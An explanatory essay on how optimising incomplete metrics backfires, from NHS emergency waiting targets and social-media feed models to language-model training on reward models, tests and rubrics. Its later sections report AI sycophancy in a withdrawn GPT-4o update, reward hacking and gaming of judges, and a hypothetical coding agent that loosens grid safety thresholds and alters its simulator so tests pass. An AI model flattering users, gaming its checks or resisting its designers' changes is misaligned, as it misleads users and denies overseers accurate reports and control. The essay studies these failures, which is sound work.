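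Measurement also helped to expose the scandal. In a study reported by National Health Executive, the data company Dr Foster said that the wider availability of hospital data had helped to identify the failings, but that targets had encouraged hospitals to hide their problems. Stafford's unusually high death rates were among the warning signs. They were more informative than its waiting times because they were not what managers had been told to fix.

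### Adding quality to the four hours

In 2011, the government tried to measure more of the goal by introducing a set of clinical quality indicators for emergency departments. These included how soon staff first assessed and treated patients, how many people left without being seen, how many came back unexpectedly within a week, and what patients thought of their care. Matthew Cooke, the national clinical director who led the work, was among those who discussed the change in the Australian article *Timeliness is important only to the extent that high-quality patient care is preserved*.

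The new indicators were well chosen to catch some side effects of hurrying. For example, a department that sent people home too early should see more of them return. But the four-hour limit and the fine for missing it stayed. Gruber and colleagues' data begin in April 2011, so they cover the indicators' first two years. In that period the spike at four hours was still very large, and the extra admissions continued. Publishing more measures evidently didn't remove the incentive to beat the deadline. It is much less clear whether the indicators improved anything else.

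A later review of clinical standards, which NHS England began in 2018, proposed replacing the four-hour target with a group of measures. One was the average time patients spent in the department. An average has no cutoff, so hospitals gain as much from saving ten minutes in the sixth hour of a stay as in the fourth. But an average can obscure a few very long stays, so the review also proposed counting stays of more than 12 hours.

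Black opposed abolishing the four-hour target, arguing that long waits were costing lives. It survived in a weaker form. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), the official standard remains 95%, but hospitals last met it nationally in 2013–14. Performance fell to 70.8% in 2022–23 and recovered to 74.9% in 2025–26. Since 2023, NHS England has set lower interim targets, including 78% for March 2026 and, most recently, 85% by 2028–29. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine calls the 85% target "still far short" of the standard.

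Lowering the threshold changes which patients the target protects. In the data from 2011–13, about 24% of visits to major departments ended in admission to the same hospital. To meet a 95% target, a department had to move most of the patients who needed a bed within the four-hour limit. It can nearly meet a 78% target with patients who go home, while leaving the sickest waiting.

The national figure also combines major departments with minor injury units, which treat simpler cases and are much faster. Major departments receive about two-thirds of visits, according to the King's Fund. If 97% of the other third met the limit, an overall score of 74.9% would mean that only about 64% of visits to major departments did. *What has the 4-hour access standard achieved?* (2014) pointed out that including minor units can distort comparisons between trusts.

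Several companion measures now close loopholes that hospitals used to exploit. The consultancy Carnall Farrar (2025) lists those for 2025–26. Ambulances should wait no more than 45 minutes to hand over a patient, which limits the old practice of keeping patients outside. No more than 10% of patients should wait over 12 hours, which gives hospitals a reason to keep attending to people who have already waited more than four. Patient Safety Learning reports that, under the plan for the following years, children's departments are to return to 95%.

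It is too early to say how much these additions have changed what hospitals do, and the starting point is poor. The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* reports that the share of patients waiting at least 12 hours has tripled since before the pandemic. People who wait that long are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who wait two hours, though some were probably sicker to begin with. The relaxed target is not clearly the cause of the longer waits, because annual visits have risen by 6.5 million since 2011–12 and hospitals struggle to free beds when many patients who are ready to leave have nowhere to go.

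Hospitals also still keep patients in corridors. In May 2026, an average of 2,241 patients were waiting in emergency department corridors during any 24-hour period, and another 669 in ward corridors. A corridor count could become a target too, but it would not measure whether patients who got a proper bed were receiving the right care. The National Audit Office found that there was still too little national measurement of whether admitted patients get the right treatment at the right time.

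## A content feed that maximises part of what its designers want

The doctors who hurried to meet the four-hour limit presumably also wanted their patients to live, even though survival earned the hospital no credit. Software that ranks posts on a social media site optimises only what its designers wrote into the target, and it can apply much more optimisation pressure than a manager can put on a hospital.

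In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model what happens when a system maximises only part of what its designers want. Their example is an imaginary content feed whose designers value four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and quality in the target.

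The value of the feed is simply the sum of the attributes, and users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen restrict how high they can go:

V = A + B + C + D

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Because the attributes are squared, each added unit of an attribute uses more room than the last. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units of room, while raising it from 9 to 10 uses 19. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero. The best possible feed then has 5 of each attribute and a value of 20.

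The software maximises A + B, which peaks at 14.1 when A and B are 7.07 each and diversity and well-being are both zero. The value of the feed is then also 14.1. Whether this is a loss depends on where the feed began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a feed that used to show posts in chronological or random order and was high in diversity and well-being. The table shows how such a feed changes as the software trades C and D for A and B, with A always equal to B and C always equal to D.

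| A and B, each | C and D, each | Target (A + B) | Value of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The trade is good at first, but by the last step the target gains 0.14 and the feed loses almost 2. Removing the last bit of diversity frees very little room for revenue, but the software does it anyway. Someone who watched only the target would see steady improvement throughout.

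A feed that starts with 1 of everything reaches the same end state, but its value rises from 4 to 14.1. The incomplete target therefore greatly improves a feed that starts out bad, even though it ruins one that starts out good.

### Why the other attributes fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem covers any number of attributes. It assumes that the target always rises with each attribute it includes, and that every attribute, included or not, uses up some of the limited resources. Under these assumptions, if the software settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the target ends at its lowest possible value.

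To prove this, suppose the software has settled on a state in which diversity is above its minimum. Lowering diversity slightly would free some resources without affecting the target, and the software could use them to raise revenue. That would raise the target, so the original state can't have been the maximum.

This is harsher than what happened to the clock packer, whose care declined only gradually. The packer enjoyed careful work and got tired of working fast, but nothing like that restrains the software.

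The theorem's assumption about resources is that more diversity always leaves less room for everything else. If a little diversity instead kept users from getting bored, and so made revenue easier to earn, the software would keep that much diversity even if its metric didn't include it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases like the village schools in Andhra Pradesh, where better reading probably helped children learn science.

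### When the loss has no limit

With this target, the software can't push the imaginary feed's value below 14.1. In other cases, the loss can be arbitrarily large. The feed can't illustrate those cases, because squares only make sense as a measure of what an attribute uses up when the attribute is above zero. Neth's 2026 philosophy paper, *Against Proxy Optimization*, has a smaller example that can, with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Value is x + y, the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the target is happiness alone. Neth sets the lowest possible beauty at zero, but the table shows what happens if it can go lower.

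| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness at the end | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Sacrificing the first 10 units of beauty below zero buys 0.07 units of happiness, and sacrificing the next 90 buys practically nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition for this. It concerns the states that the resources allow and that are worth at least some chosen level of value, ignoring any minimum on the attributes. However low that level is, these states must form a *compact* set, which here means that the set fits within a finite region and includes its own edge. Anyone who keeps moving in one direction must therefore eventually run out of resources or drop below the chosen level. According to the theorem, this condition holds exactly when every incomplete target is dangerous, meaning that optimisation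 will take value down to any chosen level, or below it, if the minimum of a left-out attribute is low enough.

The reasoning resembles the first proof. Among the states worth at least the chosen level, one has the highest target score. If the left-out attribute can still go lower, the software can reduce it to reach a higher score. Any state with a higher score must be worth less than the chosen level.

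The condition tends to hold when there are diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the value of a small increase in it divided by the resources that increase uses. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that value and resource use each add up across attributes and resource use never becomes negligible.

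### Neth's objections

Neth accepts the theorems but doubts that compactness explains why maximising an incomplete target does harm.

One objection is that the second theorem applies only if the minimum is low enough, and it may not be. In the example with happiness and beauty, suppose neither attribute can go below zero. A world that starts with 2 of each rises in value from 4 to 4.25, because the minimum prevents a loss. A world that starts with 3 of each falls from 6 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether value falls.

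The other objection is that compactness excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. If nothing can be worth less than −1,000, say, then every state that the resources allow is worth at least −1,000. Those states extend downward without end, so they don't fit in a finite region. Yet an incomplete target can do harm even if the harm has a limit.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best possible state, at least one attribute missing from the target is above its minimum. Since the software drives every attribute missing from the target to its minimum, it can't reach a best state. This conclusion is modest, because the state it reaches may still be better than doing nothing.

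*Actual Balance* is a condition under which maximising the target eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. It holds if some left-out attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Neth's example is a university department that rewards the number of papers it publishes. If any number of papers with no significance would be worse than the department's present output, maximising the number of papers will eventually make its output worse than it is now.

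Neth's conditions are about how much the left-out attributes are worth, so "balance" has a different meaning here from Budde's, which concerned how a scorecard's measures move together.

In the imaginary feed, Minimal Balance holds wherever the feed starts, because the best state has 5 of everything. Actual Balance holds for the feed that starts with a value of 19.5, since no feed without diversity can be worth more than 17.3. It fails for the one that starts with a value of 4. It also fails for a feed that starts with 4 of everything and a value of 16, but that feed still ends up worse off, at 14.1. Actual Balance guarantees harm, but as this last feed shows, harm can also occur without it.

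Both conditions are easier to apply than compactness because they only require someone to say which states are better than others, not by how much. But they still concern the final state. Neither the theorems nor Neth's conditions establish how soon the harm arrives, and a company that changes its target every few months may never reach that state.

### Naming every attribute, with the wrong weights

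The obvious response is to add the missing attributes to the target. In the imaginary feed, each addition helps. If the target is the plain sum of the attributes it names, the feed ends up worth 10 with one attribute in the target, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. However, a feed that started at 19.5 would still lose value if its target named only three.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, examine what can go wrong when a target includes every attribute that people care about. In their model, the target rises with each attribute, but it may trade the attributes off at different rates than people would.

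Suppose the feed's target is a weighted sum of all four attributes, but revenue gets too much weight. If revenue has twice the weight of each other attribute, the feed ends up worth 18.9. At three times the weight, it is worth 17.3, no better than if the target had left out one attribute. At ten times, it is worth 12.8, less than if the target had included only revenue and quality.

Cross and colleagues prove how far value can fall when a system optimises a target that rewards every attribute. They assume that the range of possible states is bounded, and they use the *frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. For any level of value below the best possible one, some target rewards every attribute and still brings value down to that level or below, however the system optimises it, if and only if some state on the frontier is worth that little. The worst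 frontier states of the imaginary feed have 10 of one attribute and none of the rest, so some target rewards all four attributes and still leaves the feed worth only 10.

In the paper's own example, an AI system runs a restaurant and has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction. Its target rises with both. But the budget is limited, and cheaper ingredients allow more meals while lowering satisfaction. If the target gives enough weight to meals, the system will give up satisfaction completely.

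Absorption therefore takes more than a measure of every missing part. The designers also need to know how much of one part is worth giving up for another, as the weighted-sum condition for scorecards required, or be sure that the frontier contains no terrible states. Hubbard's argument that anything important leaves observable traces may help them find the measures, but it doesn't give them the weights.

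Rough weights may be good enough when each attribute gets steadily harder to increase, as in the imaginary feed, but not when attributes can always be traded for one another at a fixed rate. Suppose a feed has 20 slots, and any slot can hold any of four kinds of post. If the target gives 1.01 points for one kind and 1 point for each of the others, maximising the target would fill all 20 slots with the first kind, even if the designers thought the four kinds almost equally important and wanted a mixture.

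Cross and colleagues prove only that such targets exist, and they say their results don't show how likely anyone is to end up with one. They also point out that if every attribute is named, the system will at least end up on the frontier, where no attribute can be improved without making another worse.

### Holding the rest fixed, or revising the target

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies that don't require a complete target. The first is to stop the software from changing anything the target leaves out. If diversity and well-being can't change, any gain in A + B is a gain in value. The feed that starts with 1 of everything then rises to 16 instead of 14.1. The feed that starts at 19.5 stays there, because it has no spare room. But the software then has to hold constant a possibly long list of things that nobody has measured or even written down. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit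 that this will probably remain hard to do reliably.

The second remedy is to keep revising the target so that it names the attributes with the highest current sensitivity. In the imaginary feed these are the scarcest attributes, because they take up the least room for each unit added. The feed that starts at 19.5 is short of revenue and quality, so the designers are right to name those two at first. The designers should switch the software off once all four attributes reach 5. The target is the same as in the first table, and the only difference is that the designers stop the software in time.

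Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each such step improves the outcome, but they need several assumptions. The software must not waste resources, so it may lower diversity only to raise revenue or quality. Without this assumption, it could destroy much of the feed's diversity for a negligible gain before the first revision, and the safest policy would be never to turn it on. The feed must also change slowly compared with how often the designers step in, and the software must not prevent them from changing its target or switching the software off.

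Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the designers repeatedly name only the most and the least sensitive attributes and hold the others fixed, the feed converges on the best possible state. For example, starting from a value of 19.5, they could first let the software trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, then do the same with well-being and quality, which brings the value to 20.

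Neth objects that the designers lack the measurements and knowledge this requires. Because different attributes have to enter the target at different times, the designers must be able to measure all of them. They must also know each attribute's sensitivity, or how much it adds to the true goal. If they had all that, they would hardly need an incomplete target.

Neth suggests a less demanding approach called "chill optimization", in which designers construct the best target they can, pursue it, and stop when things seem to be getting worse overall. They need only be able to tell whether things are getting better or worse, but even that may be hard. A feed might take years to damage a community, and by then an election or a rival app could be an equally plausible cause.

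### How hard to pursue a poor target

The first table suggests that stopping the software early would have been a simpler precaution. If the designers had stopped it when the target reached 12, which is at most 85% of its maximum, the feed would have lost nothing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a general result of this kind, called "Goldilocks' Law".

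They compare a system that pursues a target with one that acts on a sensible default, chosen without knowledge of the situation or of what the designer wants. In their example of the danger, a coding agent manages an electricity grid, and its target is based on the number of outages and on passing safety tests in a simulator. An incompetent agent would do little harm, because nobody would accept its changes to the code. A very capable one might find that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

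In the model, the designer can communicate only a limited amount of information about the goal, so the target is poor. Marklund and colleagues prove that however tight the limit, some target within it does better on average than the default when pursued with the right amount of pressure. The system has to choose among the default behaviours that looked equally good beforehand, and the pressure limits how far it can depart from an even mixture of them. The result's only condition is that some of these behaviours may turn out better than others. Even a slightly informative target can then shift the choice towards the better ones, without leading the system to extreme behaviour that nobody would have considered.

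The theorem shows that a useful combination of target and pressure exists, but not how to find it. The companion result, that a fully capable system will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an enormous amount of information, depends on stronger assumptions. Its basic form assumes that the system can't infer anything about other outcomes from learning how good one outcome is, which isn't true of real preferences. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption only by grouping similar outcomes together, and leave other kinds of generalisation to later work.

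Optimising a target harder doesn't always do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes recent mathematical work on the error in a target, meaning the target minus the goal. If extreme errors are rarer than extremely good results, the highest scores still tend to indicate good results, and further optimisation remains useful. If extreme errors are more common, they account for most of the highest scores, and further optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful. The noise in the support desk's monthly tallies was a mild case, because a higher tally always indicated a somewhat better representative.

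The proofs cover only certain families of probability distributions, but Maier and colleagues argue that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI because the error can grow in the many directions that the target doesn't constrain. They also say nobody can measure how common extreme errors are, since nobody can write down the true goal. That uncertainty is a good reason to leave a safety margin, as they recommend, but it also means nobody can confirm that harm is the default.

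A target can also match what people want in most cases and still lead to disaster when a system maximises it. Cross and colleagues give the example of two trains approaching a junction with two switches. The system that controls the switches scores three of the four settings exactly as people would, but gives the top score to the fourth, in which the trains collide. Checking settings at random would usually miss the error, but a system that looks for the highest score will choose the collision.

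### What happens in real feeds

None of these models contains data from a real platform. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter (now X) showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them. Twitter's ranking didn't use their answers, so the survey was a held-out measure.

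The table shows how the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the side they oppose | −0.17 |
| Whether users wanted such tweets | +0.06 |
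| Whether users wanted such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users liked the political tweets the algorithm chose less than the most recent political tweets, but across all topics they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. This outcome is much milder than the theorem's, in which everything missing from the target falls to its minimum. Engagement partly reflects what people want, so a target based on it protects their wishes to some extent. Users can also leave if the feed becomes bad enough.

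In April 2023 the target of Twitter's algorithm covered ten kinds of predicted engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Using ten measures instead of one adds little protection for unmeasured goals if an infuriating tweet raises several of the measures at once.

The weights may have made this worse. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, comparing the values they professed, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, with the values expressed in posts. The posts of the accounts people followed matched their own values moderately well (an average correlation of 0.30). But the values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was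 much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues think replies are part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies were much less closely related to those values, and Democrats' replies went slightly against them. People often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Cross and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a target includes a useful signal but gives another one far too much weight. The explanation is still tentative because the data on users' own engagement came from only 149 people, and nobody has tested whether changing the weight on replies would change which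 values the feed promotes.

Milli and colleagues also tested a feed based on what users say they want. For each person, they built it from the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less partisan than Twitter's own ranking and contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and political hostility, and more happiness.

However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by people on the other political side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new feed was no better than Twitter's at improving how readers felt about their opponents. The survey covered what each user wants to see, but not how users' reading affects everybody else, which is also part of the goal. In terms of the imaginary feed, the survey was a better proxy for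 the quality of engagement, but it left out diversity and much of the community's well-being.

Adding a third signal, hostility, helped. Many tweets had the same rating, and the researchers had broken these ties at random. When they used hostility to break them instead, hostile content fell sharply, and readers saw no more from their own side than in the other feeds. A signal can evidently help even if it only decides between posts that users like equally.

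These results came from rearranging about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. So a platform choosing from millions of posts might get better or worse results. It's also unclear how much a feed changes people in the long run. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on political polarisation.

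Many platforms already give survey answers some weight in their rankings, and Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven of them agreed this can help keep users. Engagement still dominates, partly because few people answer surveys. If surveys counted for more, people who write posts for a living would have a reason to learn what earns a good rating. Nobody wrote the tweets in the study with the survey in mind, but its results suggest that these writers would learn to avoid insulting their readers' side and would have little reason to stop insulting the other side.

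## Language models trained on ratings, tests and rubrics

Developers of language models have automated the trial and error that people who write posts for a living use to find out what earns a good rating. A model first learns to predict text and to imitate good answers. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, it writes several answers to a prompt, and each gets a score from users' ratings, software tests or another model acting as a judge. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats this over thousands of prompts.

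Training a model on a score targets that score more strongly than a bonus does. A bonus only gives workers a reason to change, whereas training directly changes the model in whatever direction raises the score. Qualities the model learned in the imitation stage but the score doesn't measure can survive if losing them wouldn't raise the score. If losing them would raise it, they are in the same position as diversity in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's imaginary feed, which was left out of the feed's target.

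### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score then becomes the target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimise a language model too hard for such a score. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimised a language model for the proxies' scores and used the gold score as a held-out measure.

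In the simplest version, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best. Let d measure how far this selection moves the answers away from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where α sets the initial gain and β how quickly it turns into a loss. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and by the time d reaches 5 the whole gain has gone. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout. Reinforcement learning gave a curve with a different formula but a similar rise and fall.

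Gao and colleagues point out that if the proxy's errors were only ordinary noise, like that in the support desk's tallies, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy's. It fell instead, so something else must have gone wrong at high scores. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports much the same pattern in methods that train on people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

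How much optimisation a proxy can bear depends on how much its makers know about the goal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the largest gain that M comparisons between answers can support:

gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K).

K is the optimisation pressure, equal to d², and M is the number of comparisons. Once K passes roughly log M, more pressure brings no further gain and may do harm. This limit rises very slowly with data. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range Aouad and colleagues tested, √(log M) grows by only about 40%. The formula fitted their results closely, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several of the tests, so the exact shape is uncertain.

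A more accurate judge isn't necessarily a better one to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes training models to write stories using two kinds of judge, one that gave its verdict directly and one that reasoned first. On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a large reference judge. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the direct judge produced the better story-writing model, according to the same reference judge. In one comparison, the model's rating peaked at 961 with the direct judge, while with the reasoning judge it peaked at 803 and then fell to 501.

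These results need some caution because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, the reference judge itself gave direct verdicts, and a smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. If the finding holds up, developers have the same problem as the shop owner who judged the customer survey by its old records.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within four days because the model had become too *sycophantic*, or eager to please. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

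OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. An update added another signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was an example of absorption, and it seemed reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

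An added signal can outweigh the primary one without making it any less accurate. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than an honest one on the primary signal, but 3 points higher on users' ratings. If ratings have 30% of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points. If ratings have 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.5 points.

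Flattery here works like the shop assistant's pleading for top marks, so this was mostly gaming, though no person had to intend it. The new signal's contribution is harder to judge because OpenAI changed several things at once, says the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse, and calls its own explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured it. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

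The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. An answer that pleased people for a moment would raise both the training score and the trial results, much as begging could raise both of the shop's surveys.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it promised to make sycophancy tests part of the release process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the figures look good, but it did not describe the tests.

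One way to measure flattery is to see whether a chatbot argues differently depending on what the user already wants. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning than if it opposed it.

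Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Sycophancy was therefore still common in 2026, but these results showed no sign that competition for users was making it worse.

The chatbot damaged people's decisions less than experts had feared. It brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because it also gave them useful information. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to push such people further apart. A version modified to be much more sycophantic brought choices together less. Users found that version less useful and less enjoyable, and were, if anything, less willing to use it again.

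This makes it less likely that more flattery always makes a model more popular, though existing models may already flatter people about as much as people like. The decisions were also mostly impersonal. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study of personal conflicts in which people who talked to a flattering AI were less willing to make amends than those who talked to one designed not to flatter.

### Code that passes its tests

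Software tests are an attractive target for training because a program either returns the right result or doesn't, and flattery can't affect the outcome. But tests cover only part of what makes code good.

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much of code quality tests fail to measure. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and checked its code with tests that the projects' developers had written. The code passed 38% of the time. METR's staff then manually reviewed 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

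| Fault | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting, style or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests indicated little except that the main function worked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the time a human developer took to do the whole task.

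With only four passing submissions, the percentages are very rough, and METR's staff don't maintain these projects. METR (2026) therefore recruited four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so maintainers evidently disagree with each other or change their minds. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68. Even so, about half of the AI submissions that passed the tests would not have been merged. The models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores.

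Some of the rejected code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

These faults look like neglect, since the model in the first study never saw the tests and METR checked that it hadn't written code to fit them. METR also excluded several runs in which the model had found the human solution online. But neither study compared a model before and after training on tests, so they can't show that the training made documentation or style worse. The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. Test scores leave out a good deal, as the count of merged pull requests did at the company that doubled its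 output, but the qualities they don't measure can still improve.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) compared a model's answers to 320 held-out legal questions before and after it was trained against an automatic score. The training score rose, while the share of correct answers fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words, with more citations and legal jargon. This was gaming, because the additions made the answers look expert without helping to answer the question.

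Models can also cheat more deliberately when asked to. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) uses a collection of thousands of runs in which agents exploited a task after a prompt encouraged them to, and the checker still rewarded them.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

No test can check an answer to a question about a sick child, and a single mark out of ten leaves the judge to decide what matters. A *rubric* breaks a good answer into a list of criteria that a judge can check one at a time. Rubrics are how AI training now absorbs unmeasured goals into the metric, since developers can write a criterion for anything that answers neglect.

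Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a good answer to work from. The simplest way to turn these into a reward is a weighted sum:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. The rubric has one essential criterion (say when to seek emergency care), two important ones (ask the baby's age, explain how to take a temperature) and one optional one (recommend fluids), for a total weight of 2.7. An answer that gives only the emergency advice earns 1/2.7, or 37%, while an answer that omits it but meets the other three criteria earns 1.7/2.7, or 63%.

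The alternative, which did best in the experiments, is to show the judge the whole list and ask for one overall score. On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher than models trained on a plain mark out of ten. The rubrics had to be specific to each prompt, because a fixed list of general virtues such as concision and correctness worked poorly.

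The gain on HealthBench probably overstates the benefit, because HealthBench also grades by rubric and the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged responses in both training and evaluation. On multiple-choice science questions, which can be graded without a rubric, the improvement was 7%. Rubrics can also help when answers are checkable. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining rubrics with checks of the final answer did better than either alone.

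### Criteria met in letter only

The judge has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, and a model in training can find out where the judge is lenient. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Gaming here means that training raises the part of a model's score that comes from the judge's bias, instead of the quality of its answers. For example, if the judge is biased towards long answers, the model can learn to write them.

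Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by training models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one. Three leading models from different companies served as a held-out panel. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

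With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A lenient judge will credit some bad answers even if nobody exploits it, so a rising share is better evidence of gaming than a high one.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 of these wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size. In the first, a criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some, such as a drug without its dose. In the second, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied. In the third, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many.

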